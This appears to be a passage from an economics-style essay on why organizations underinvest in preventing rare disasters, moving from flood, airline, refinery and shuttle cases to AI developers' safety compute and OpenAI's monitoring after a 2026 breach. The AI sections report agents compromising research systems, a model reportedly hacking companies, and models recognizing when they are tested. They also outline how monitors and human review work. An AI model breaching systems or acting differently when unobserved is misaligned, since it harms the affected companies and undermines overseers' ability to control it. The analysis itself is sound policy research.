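Governments also choose between preventing damage and paying for it afterward. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared presidential election results in US counties from 1988 to 2004 with government disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness. Doubling relief payments before an election raised its vote share by about half a percentage point.

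Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. Under the rule for a prevention budget, that return would mean the government was spending much too little. But an official who wants to win the next election may do better by neglecting preparedness and spending generously on relief after a disaster. A manager who expects to leave before a cut in prevention causes a loss is in a similar position.

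The $15 estimate comes from a statistical analysis of how damage varied with earlier preparedness spending, not from engineering studies of particular levees or warning systems. Its main weakness is that places receiving more money may differ in risk from those receiving less, or may receive it at an unusual time, such as just after a disaster. Suppose a county suffers $10 million of damage in one year out of ten and none in the others, and receives $500,000 for preparedness after each bad year. Its expected damage the next year is $1 million, which is $9 million less than the year before, even if the money achieves nothing. Someone who simply compared the two years would conclude that each dollar had prevented $18 of damage. Such comparisons can also understate the benefit of spending, if officials send money to places where the danger is growing.

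Even if the true return were only a tenth of the estimate, a dollar of spending would prevent $1.50 of damage and still be worthwhile. The estimate is a weaker guide to the return on a very large program, because the best projects would run out.

It is less clear whether voters are to blame. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes a 2022 study by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, which found that the public is more interested in preparedness than legislators assume. If so, the problem is partly that politicians misjudge voters. The two findings are compatible, however, because people may sincerely support preparedness when surveyed and still not notice, when they vote, that a flood was prevented. In survey research, people in hurricane zones and fire-prone areas were no more willing than others to support preparedness spending.

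### Flood insurance after a flood

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) found that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities jumped in the year after a large regional flood, then steadily fell back to its earlier level. The increase was detectable for nine years, according to Insurance Business' *Plugging the flood insurance protection gap with behavioral economics*.

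Whether people buy flood insurance shows how seriously they take the danger, because they have to pay for it every year before knowing whether there will be a flood. But the insurance is not prevention spending, because it only pays for damage.

Households cancel their insurance after several dry years too quickly for rational updating of their risk estimates to explain it well. Suppose a homeowner begins with beliefs equivalent to having seen one flood in 50 years, and so puts the yearly risk at 2 percent. A flood raises the estimate to 2/51, or 3.9 percent. After nine dry years it is still 2/60, or 3.3 percent, and it would take 49 dry years to return to 2 percent. If older floods instead lose 20 percent of their weight every year, a flood has only 13 percent of its original influence after nine years.

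Gallagher concludes that people either forget past floods or never knew about many of them. In an article about the study, Gallagher noted that homeowners gave little weight to floods from many years earlier, even though official maps summarize the risk. A newcomer who has never heard of a 1975 flood isn't irrational to ignore it, but could have learned about the danger from the maps.

Communities that had not flooded also bought more insurance if they were in the same television market as one that had, but their increase was about one-third as large as in the flooded communities. This suggests that news coverage matters. The main reason for doubt is that places in the same television market are often close together, so residents may learn something real about the local weather or the state of a river from a nearby flood.

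The economist Carolyn Kousky has offered a different explanation for much of the increase in flooded places. People who receive certain federal disaster aid must buy flood insurance, so some bought policies because they were required to, not because they had changed their minds. The requirement can't easily explain why insurance also rose in communities that had not flooded, since residents there would have had little reason to receive the aid.

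### How far companies resemble households

People spend more on protection after a breach or disaster they can see, even if it happened to someone else. Other companies increased their security budgets because of the Anthem breach, and television coverage of a flood seems to have led people whose own homes weren't flooded to buy insurance. Investors also respond to other companies' losses. Kamiya and colleagues found that when a company suffered a cyberattack, its competitors' stocks fell by an average of 0.37 percent in the three days around the announcement.

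There is much less evidence that companies later cut their spending again. The effect on security hiring was strongest after three months, but companies stop advertising jobs once they have filled them. Board oversight was still increasing two years after an attack. The clearest case of a temporary reaction involves hurricanes. Olivier Dessaint and Adrien Matray found in a 2017 study that companies near but outside a disaster area built up their cash reserves as if their own risk had risen, then let them fall again, although their actual risk had not changed. Cash helps a company survive a loss rather than prevent it, but professional managers made the decision.

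One reason for the difference may be that a household must renew its flood insurance every year, like the expiring protection in Meyer's second experiment, whereas a board committee lasts until the board abolishes it. A study of board committees would not show whether a company had gradually stopped its regular security training.

Households are also poor stand-ins for companies because they rarely employ anyone to assess flood risk, and some may expect government help after a flood. A large company employs security specialists and answers to regulators. Voters are even less like a company's board, because they choose between candidates on many issues at once and a single voter has almost no influence on how much the government spends. They are more like shareholders, who also can't see the losses that prevention avoided.

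A frontier AI developer has plenty of specialists, so it probably resembles the companies in these studies more than the households. If one developer had a serious, well-publicized incident, safety staff at the others might find it easier to get money, as security chiefs did after Anthem, but they might have trouble hiring enough qualified people to spend it quickly. They would have no such incident to cite when asking for money to prevent a kind of harm that has not happened to any developer.

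## Accident records and case studies of companies

A company can hire more security staff after a breach without making the next breach any less likely. Airlines, rocket operators and drug makers have had enough failures for researchers to study whether companies fail less often after a failure.

### Do accidents make companies safer?

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, followed 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They had 1,346 accidents and incidents, where an incident is an event that could have affected safety but did no serious harm. The average rate was about four events per 100,000 departures. Each additional event in one year was associated with only 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures the next year, about 1 percent of the average.

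Airlines seemed to learn much more when their accidents had varied causes. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures. Once the analysis included variety, the number of past events no longer had a detectable effect. An executive told the researchers about an airline that had two very different accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to put covers back on two engines, which lost their oil in flight. The airline looked for a connection and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had contributed to both. If both accidents had been pilot errors, it might have just blamed the pilots.

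Airlines that flew many types of aircraft also improved as the industry gained experience, while those with few types did not. The airlines with many types may have learned from other airlines' accidents. But Haunschild and Sullivan measured industry experience by the miles that all airlines had flown, which rose as technology and regulation improved, so those changes could also explain the result. Airlines can fail to act even on a specific warning from another airline. Investigators of the Concorde crash in 2000 found that British Airways had recommended changes to the plane's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France had not made them.

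Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai reported stronger learning in a 2010 study of organizations that launch rockets. The study covered more than 4,600 launches from 1957 to 2004, 426 of which failed, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. They kept an estimated 89 percent of what they learned from a failure after one year, but only 34 percent of what they learned from a success. At those rates, 56 percent of the knowledge from a failure would remain after five years, compared with less than 1 percent from a success. The organizations learned little from near misses, which is consistent with the near-miss experiments.

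Some of this apparent learning may be a statistical artifact. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) simulated 1,000 attempts at a task with a constant 1 percent chance of failure, so that no learning could occur. They then applied a standard method, which relates each outcome to the number of earlier successes and failures. Each earlier failure appeared to lower the chance of another by three percentage points, although the true chance was only 1 percent throughout. This happens because the attempts after one failure are all successes until the next failure. In such data, failure seems to become more likely as successes accumulate, and less likely once another failure is added to the count.

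Bennett and Snyder list the airline and launch studies among those with similar models, but they did not reanalyze either. The launch study looks more vulnerable to the flaw because it counts all earlier successes and failures. Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study counts only the last three years, and the flaw doesn't obviously explain why the variety of causes should matter. When Bennett and Snyder applied a different method to liver transplants, they found little evidence that surgical teams learned from failed operations.

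### How the lesson of a serious error fades

Even a company that learns from a failure may not stay careful. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, studied drug companies after serious errors, such as safety problems that forced a drug off the market or led to a prominent new warning on its label. Of 146 companies, 48 had such an error between 1997 and 2004, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Afterward they applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles about new clinical trials. These changes then weakened, and the companies turned their attention back to innovation, which led to new errors.

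The researchers blame staff turnover, complacency, new executives and pressure from investors. But regulators may demand extra trials after a safety problem, and some testing would stop when those trials ended. A company that develops more new drugs also has more chances to make a serious error, even if it is just as careful with each one. So the return of errors doesn't prove the companies forgot what they had learned.

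Polidoro argues that a period without serious errors does not justify a weaker focus on safety. The calculations for quiet years suggest that it can justify a somewhat smaller budget, provided that the danger is stable and the safety work was not the reason for the lack of errors. Liu and Triantis also point out, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, that companies that put more emphasis on safety have fewer errors, and therefore fewer failures to learn from. They base this on a simulation and add no new data.

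### Debt, earnings targets and injuries

A company may also neglect safety because it is short of money. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) compared the debts of 2,251 US companies with injuries at 25,380 of their workplaces from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, the injury rate at the same workplace was 5.6 percent higher the next year. The rate of injuries that made an employee miss at least a day of work was 6.5 percent higher.

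Bad management could cause both debt and injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. A tax break in 2004 let some companies bring home foreign profits cheaply. The credit freeze of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due then. Changes in the oil price affected how much cash oil producers had for their other businesses. All three tests broadly suggest that more cash leads to fewer injuries, and a typical increase in cash flow cut the injury rate by an estimated 8 to 12 percent. The oil test involved only 19 affected companies, but few other explanations would fit three unrelated events.

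In the Gordon-Loeb model, a company can always find the money for a worthwhile precaution. In practice, a company short of cash may be unable to buy new equipment even when it knows the equipment would pay for itself in five years.

Even managers with enough cash may cut corners on safety to satisfy the stock market. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers who narrowly meet a forecast may have strained to reach it. The study used more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. About one worker in 24 was injured at the companies that narrowly met forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, OHS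 Insider reports. With other factors controlled for, the injury rate was 5 to 15 percent higher when a company narrowly met its forecast. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

Some outside pressure may make workplaces safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, especially where internal oversight was weak. Analysts may improve safety by asking about it, but they may also harm it by setting profit targets that a company can barely reach. Lenders' influence seems less helpful. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety worsened when a company broke the terms of a loan and its creditors gained more control.

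These studies measure injuries rather than prevention spending, which Cohn and Wardlaw say companies rarely track. Injuries are common, at about four per 100 workers a year. If managers cut precautions even when more injuries soon follow, they have even less reason to keep precautions against an explosion that may not happen for decades, though these studies did not test that.

### Why a cut can look like a success

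Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain how a cut in prevention can seem to work. Output depends on how many hours people spend on production and how much they produce per hour. Maintenance and training take time away from production but keep productivity from falling. When managers cut them, production hours rise immediately, while equipment and skills deteriorate gradually.

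Suppose a crew spends 80 hours a week on production and 20 on maintenance, and makes one unit per production hour. A manager moves 10 hours a week from maintenance to production, so weekly output rises from 80 units to 90. Productivity then falls by 2 percent a month.

| Month after the cut | Production hours per week | Units per hour | Weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 80 | 1.00 | 80 |
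| 1 | 90 | 1.00 | 90 |
| 7 | 90 | 0.89 | 80 |
| 13 | 90 | 0.78 | 71 |

In the first year after a manager cuts maintenance, total output is still about 1 percent higher than it would have been without the cut, so the annual results look fine. By the second year, output is well below its old level, and the manager may blame lazy workers, demand more production hours and cut maintenance again. This makes productivity fall faster.

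Reversing the cut also looks like a mistake at first. If the manager restored the 20 hours of maintenance in month 13, output would drop from 71 units to 63 before recovering. A manager who expected to change jobs within a few months would have little reason to restore the hours.

Repenning and Sterman's account comes from case studies and modeling, so it explains how companies can get into this trap but not how many do. The warning signs are even weaker for rare disasters. For example, cutting an alarm's maintenance might not affect output until the alarm fails to sound.

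### BP's refinery at Texas City

In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit that processed ingredients for gasoline. Flammable liquid escaped through an old vent stack that opened directly into the air, and the vapor exploded. The accident killed 15 people and injured about 180. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the US Chemical Safety Board put part of the blame on cost-cutting, including a decision not to replace a worn valve.

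The board traced the budget decisions to BP's merger with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, at the end of 1998. BP then told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent, and asked for another 25 percent cut for 2005. Both owners passed up chances to connect the stack to a flare, which would have burned off escaping gas safely. Flammable vapor had escaped from the stack several times in the previous decade. Two months before the explosion, consultants who had surveyed the workforce told managers that many employees were afraid of dying at work.

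The refinery had a low rate of ordinary injuries, such as falls and cuts, and managers took this as a sign that the site was safe. But precautions against falls don't prevent a tower from overflowing.

BP made more than $15 billion in profit in 2004, so it could have afforded a flare. Its managers were working to a cost target the company had set itself. The explosion cost BP more than $1.5 billion, so lowering the yearly probability of such an accident by 1 in 1,000 was worth $1.5 million a year to the company, before counting the harm to anyone else. Connecting one stack to a flare would very likely have cost less than it was worth to BP, so this is a fairly strong case of private underinvestment.

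### The shuttle Columbia

When NASA launched the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had also come off during a launch of Atlantis three months earlier and damaged one of the booster rockets, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). NASA did little to follow up because the Atlantis mission had succeeded. After the loss of Columbia, investigators conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

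The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to regard foam loss as a maintenance problem because it happened so often. After the Atlantis launch they asked for an analysis, but kept flying while it was unfinished. Foam had not destroyed a shuttle on any of the program's 112 flights before Columbia's last mission. By the same formula as for a company's quiet years, that record could not rule out an average of one loss every 38 flights.

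The board also described a decade in which the shuttle program lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power while NASA pressed to finish part of the International Space Station by February 2004. The board argued that budget and schedule pressure had weakened the program's safety organization. This is a less direct connection between money and the accident than at Texas City, where the owners had turned down specific improvements. While Columbia was in orbit, managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing, which would have cost very little compared with the mission. A larger budget might have paid for more safety staff, but managers still might not have listened to them.

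### What investigations leave out

Investigators studied both accidents knowing the outcome, which makes a vapor release or a piece of loose foam look like an obvious warning. Managers at a refinery or a space agency receive many warnings every year, and most come to nothing. A fairer judgment would consider what the managers could have known at the time and what it would have cost to act on every warning that looked equally serious.

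Accident records also have a selection problem, because nobody opens a major investigation into a budget cut that wasn't followed by a disaster. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 chemical plants cut their safety budgets, and this doubles each plant's yearly risk of a disaster from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Over five years, there would be about three disasters at the plants that made cuts and three or four at the others. Investigators would find budget cuts before almost half of the disasters, yet about 297 of the 300 plants that made cuts would have had none. If the cuts had no effect at all, they would still precede about 30 percent of the disasters. An investigator who doesn't know how many plants made cuts therefore can't tell from the disasters alone whether the cuts raised the risk.

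The case studies can still show that a warning reached a manager who had the power to act on it, which broad accident statistics cannot. The injury studies are better evidence of how budget cuts affect risk, because they include workplaces where nothing went wrong.

### Year 2000 repairs

Organizations do sometimes spend heavily to prevent a loss that none of them has suffered. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. A bank's software might have charged a century of interest on a new loan. American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs, by the US Commerce Department's estimate, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

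Everyone knew when the Y2K bug would take effect, so managers could not hope that it would happen only after they had left. Programmers could find the fault by reading the code and check their repairs by setting a test computer's clock forward. A company that ignored such a well-known problem could expect lawsuits, and US securities regulators required listed companies to report on their progress. Competitors had to make similar repairs by the same deadline, so paying for them put a company at little disadvantage. Companies could also learn from some early failures. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers because they couldn't handle credit cards that expired in 2000.

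Even so, most organizations acted late. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about two-digit years in the 1970s, but organizations did most of the work in the second half of the 1990s. Some of this delay was sensible, because companies expected to replace many of the old programs before 2000.

Whether American organizations spent the right amount on Y2K repairs is still disputed. Italy and some other countries did much less and had few serious failures, which suggests that part of the American spending was unnecessary. But those countries may have relied less on old software, and they benefited from repairs that international suppliers had already made. Judging the prevention budget requires knowing what would have failed without the repairs, and we can't infer that from how few failures occurred.

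### The Onagawa nuclear plant

When Tohoku Electric planned Japan's Onagawa nuclear plant around 1970, a review of historical records suggested that a tsunami there would be about 3 meters high. Yanosuke Hirai, a civil engineer and former vice president of the company, argued for a much greater margin because he knew how far earlier tsunamis in the region had reached. The company built the plant 14.8 meters above sea level.

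The tsunami of March 2011 was about 13 meters high at the Onagawa nuclear plant. The earthquake had lowered the ground there by about a meter, which left the site less than a meter above the water. All three reactors shut down safely. At Fukushima Daiichi, farther from the center of the earthquake, the Tokyo Electric Power Company had cut down a bluff and built its first reactors on ground 10 meters above sea level. A wave of about 14 meters flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

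Japanese law made both companies liable without limit for nuclear accidents, and both could recover their costs through regulated electricity prices. Those conditions made it easier to pay for prevention, but they can't explain why only Tohoku Electric chose such a high site. Hirai's influence seems to have mattered, and so did the coast's history of destructive tsunamis, including those in 869, 1611, 1896 and 1933. Tohoku Electric had never lost a plant to a tsunami, but it could learn from those that struck long before the company existed.

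Choosing a higher site before construction costs far less than protecting a finished plant. In 2008 Tokyo Electric's engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 meters could strike Fukushima Daiichi, but managers asked for further study instead of building new defenses.

Onagawa is famous because a tsunami hit it. If a company had paid for the same safety margin at a plant on a coast where no tsunami came, the money would look wasted, even if the decision was just as good.

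### Which of these conditions apply to AI

| Condition | Year 2000 repairs | Onagawa | Catastrophic AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known date | Yes | No | No |
| Relevant past events | A few early failures | Centuries of tsunamis | Smaller incidents only |
| Way to check the protection | Set the clock forward | Compare heights in meters | Tests that cover only some dangers |
| Competitors bear similar costs | Mostly | Little competition | Not reliably |

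Some dangers from AI resemble the Year 2000 fault, which engineers could test for by setting a computer's clock forward. A developer can search its own systems for security holes, repair them and then hire people to attempt a break-in. But it has no equivalent test for how a future model will behave when nobody is watching, because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

AI developers could decide not to release a model until certain tests are complete. The release date would then be a deadline by which other people had to listen to safety staff. Companies could not postpone the year 2000 when they were fixing date bugs in their software, but managers under pressure from a competitor can weaken a model's tests or declare them finished.

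Tohoku Electric's approach may be more useful when nobody can estimate the danger well. It added a large margin at the design stage, when doing so was relatively cheap. A developer could likewise limit what a model can access before customers depend on it. The developer would find it harder to decide how large a margin to add, though, because Hirai could compare the site's height with the height of past waves, while no similar scale exists for the protection that another $10 million of safety research would buy.

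## What AI developers' own records show about safety spending

On September 17, 2026, days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of the company's research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute as one of three things the public should be able to track. The other two are how much AI research AI itself performs and how well a company oversees its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own.

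*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose compute as a measure partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Outsiders can check how a company uses its chips more easily than how its researchers spend their time.

### What the 6 percent includes

IT之家 reports that Anthropic left out projects that improve both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers. The company therefore calls 6 percent a conservative estimate. If another 10 percent of research compute went to projects that serve both purposes, counting them as safety work would raise the share to 16 percent without any change in the work itself. Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capability research, because companies could otherwise reframe their work to make it look safer.

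Anthropic's caveat that safety research needs less compute than frontier training probably explains less of its low safety share than it appears to. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final training of released models took only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute. Most of the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. At two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training took 22.6 and 12.3 percent. If Anthropic resembles these companies, removing final training from the total would raise its safety share only to between 6.6 and 7.8 percent. The caveat may still apply to the earlier experiments, since studying a finished model can take far less compute than training dozens of trial versions.

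The figure also covers only one week, so a large training run that began or ended then would have changed the share even if the safety researchers' work had stayed the same. According to IT之家, Anthropic calls its measurements a prototype and says that comparing companies would require common methods and independent checks.

### A rough estimate in dollars

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI companies, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. Epoch took the research figure from a press report of what the company spent on training. It calculated the customer figure from Anthropic's revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40 percent, which leaves 60 percent of revenue as the cost of serving customers. On these figures, research took about 60 percent of the compute budget.

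Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If 60 percent of that still went to research, and if the July week was typical of the quarter, safety research used about $360 million of compute, or $28 million a week. The table shows how this estimate changes with research's share of the total.

| Research as a share of compute spending | Research compute in the quarter | Safety compute in the quarter, at 6% | Safety compute over four such quarters |
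|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $4.0 billion | $240 million | $1.0 billion |
| 60% | $6.0 billion | $360 million | $1.4 billion |
| 75% | $7.5 billion | $450 million | $1.8 billion |

The 60 percent is the weakest assumption. Demand for Anthropic's models has grown quickly, so customers may now use a larger share of the compute, and Epoch AI calls its 2025 estimates somewhat speculative. The $10 billion also includes infrastructure, some of which may not have been in use yet. Finally, 6 percent of compute may not be 6 percent of its cost, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, as Denain and Wu note. If Anthropic counted calculations rather than hours of chip time, safety research probably cost more than the table shows.

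None of these amounts include salaries. Anthropic spent roughly $2.9 billion in 2025 on everything other than compute, but Epoch AI could not separate staff costs from other expenses, so there is no good way to estimate what the safety researchers cost.

By the rule for a prevention budget, spending $1.4 billion a year to prevent a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage is worthwhile for society if it lowers the yearly probability by at least 0.14 percentage points. That is a small reduction if the yearly risk is 5 percent, but if the risk is 0.1 percent, even eliminating it would not be enough.

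Safety spending can also grow a lot while its percentage share stays the same. If safety's share had been 6 percent throughout 2025 as well, it would have used about $246 million of compute that year. At the 2026 rate, the same share is worth almost six times as much, though capability research would have grown by the same factor.

### Other developers and OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

Companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute, as Denain and Wu point out, so there is little to compare with Anthropic's 6 percent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes in detail how the company's researchers use AI agents but does not report what share of compute goes to safety. It is not clear that Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has published such a figure.

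Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates Google DeepMind's total compute at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit). The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products. If DeepMind announced that 6 percent of its compute went to safety, that could mean anywhere from 60,000 to 150,000 of these units. The same uncertainty applies to Meta.

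In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Later that month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent, and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Kahn relied on unnamed people familiar with the team's work, but their account agrees with what Leike had said publicly.

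The pledge was also vague. Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect an equal amount each year or most of it at the end. And because the pledge covered compute secured by 2023, it would have amounted to a shrinking share of OpenAI's total as the company added more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year. If its compute grew that fast, 20 percent of the 2023 total would be 6.7 percent of the total a year later and 0.7 percent after three years. OpenAI could have kept its promise and still spent a smaller share on this work in 2026 than Anthropic spends on safety research.

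OpenAI promised to spend heavily on preventing a harm that had never happened, but nothing forced it to keep that promise when the compute became valuable for other things. Whether a legal minimum for safety spending would work better depends partly on whether regulators can define safety work more precisely than OpenAI did.

### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, lists the changes the company made after the breach of Hugging Face that July. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. It had also tightened the isolation of systems where models run code and expanded its monitoring.

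OpenAI attributed the urgency to the breach by models being tested for hacking ability and to strong results on August 7 from a different, unreleased model called Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

Because there were two triggers, an incident and a test, it is harder to tell how much of this investment was reactive, but the dates help. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. This was more than two weeks before the Astra results, so it was clearly a response to the incident. The extra restrictions on Astra came after August 7 in response to a test, before Astra had harmed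 anyone, so they are an example of the preventive investment that this kind of company supposedly doesn't make.

Still, the breach had happened only a few weeks before the Astra results arrived, and OpenAI's staff were already rebuilding its defenses. OpenAI might have responded more mildly to the same results in June. It is harder to tell whether the breach or the results led to the two-week pause. The August post mentions both, while the September report says OpenAI paused after the breach.

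The new monitoring is the most expensive of the changes whose costs have been published. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity for every piece of text it generates. They send anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used to run the models it covers. According to Constantin, the company said it would not bill customers for the monitoring.

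This 20 percent has nothing to do with the 20 percent in the 2023 pledge, and neither can be set beside Anthropic's 6 percent.

| Figure | Work it covers | Total it is divided by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20% (2023 pledge) | Research on controlling much smarter AI | Compute secured by July 2023, over four years |
| Anthropic, 6% (July 2026) | Safety research, without classifiers or mixed projects | One week of research and development compute |
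| OpenAI, 20% (August 2026) | Monitoring of models | Compute used to run the monitored models |

The monitoring's dollar cost depends on how much compute it covers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Monitoring a tenth of that compute would cost $1 billion a year, or 2 percent of the total.

By comparison, the direct cost of the breach seems to have been small. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that outside experts put the compute OpenAI used to investigate it at $4 million to $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than three hours of OpenAI's planned compute spending. The full cost was certainly larger, since it includes engineering work, delayed research and damage to the company's reputation. But a company that expected only more incidents like this one would be unlikely to accept the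 cost of a two-week pause to prevent them.

A more likely explanation is that the breach changed what OpenAI's leaders thought a stronger model might do. Kamiya and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about companies that changed how they oversaw risk after a cyberattack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the OpenAI breach "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", as quoted in Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. His remark suggests that experiencing the risk affected him more than reading about it had. That doesn't make the response irrational, because the breach was also evidence that OpenAI's containment could fail.

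Before the breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, so it did not monitor some runs in which models could use tools. The technology for wider coverage existed, so the obstacle was mostly price. In August, the company thought it worth paying for a great deal of prevention that it had not been paying for in early July. But OpenAI's account doesn't include how likely a breach looked beforehand or how much the extra monitoring would have helped, so we can't conclude from it that the earlier spending was too low.

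OpenAI blocked the route its models had used and also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models above a certain capability use tools. This is better than fixing only the last failure. The monitoring has to be paid for every day, while much of the cost of the stronger isolation comes at the start, so the monitoring is more likely to be cut back over time. It is too early to know whether OpenAI will cut either.

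### Where the paused compute went

OpenAI published figures showing that a pause can sacrifice much less compute than it affects. In the week after August 7, compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the reduction.

These numbers imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. Researchers told the company they had found other uses for the compute they could no longer use on Astra. The restrictions may still have reduced the danger, since Astra was the model that worried OpenAI most. But most of the affected compute went to other training and experiments, some of which probably advanced capabilities too.

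This also makes the loss from a pause hard to measure. OpenAI lost whatever its researchers would have learned from running Astra that week, minus what they learned from the experiments they ran instead. Outsiders can't estimate that difference, and OpenAI may not be able to either.

### Anthropic's delay without an incident

According to Constantin, Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down. But on November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that smaller-scale research would continue and that no incident had prompted the decision.

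If so, the company gave up something valuable to prevent a loss it had not suffered. But its bioweapon filters had been off during millions of chats with contractors, and by August, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, it had also said that Claude hacked three companies. These incidents may have influenced the decision even if none of them directly caused it.

Anthropic also had a warning that didn't depend on any incident. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in its early November filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. A company meets this threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible reason. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already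 crossed it. If the measurement led to the delay, Anthropic acted before suffering a loss, as a company must when even the first loss would be unacceptable.

Nine months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction by dropping its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, said that under the earlier policy, if Anthropic believed its models' capabilities had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

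A company can want to be free to pause without wanting to be obliged to, so the two decisions conflict less than they seem to. In the race models, a developer that has to stop while its rivals continue may lose its lead to a less careful one, which is another reason to avoid the obligation. By November, OpenAI had paused some of its own training, and Transformer reports that more than a thousand employees of frontier companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help make it possible to slow AI development deliberately. Both companies endorsed the statement. By then, Anthropic may have expected a short delay to harm it less than it would have in February.

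But a company makes an advance commitment before it knows how much it will lose by stopping, and managers who later want to avoid that loss have to break a public promise. With a voluntary delay, managers decide both when it starts and when the work is good enough to end it. The November decision is therefore evidence that Anthropic was willing to wait six weeks under that month's conditions, but it is little evidence of what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

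The delay may also have a small effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. A few weeks earlier, their colleague Lifland (2026) had explained in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* why delaying training runs achieves little by itself. If researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, the next model benefits from all of them at once.

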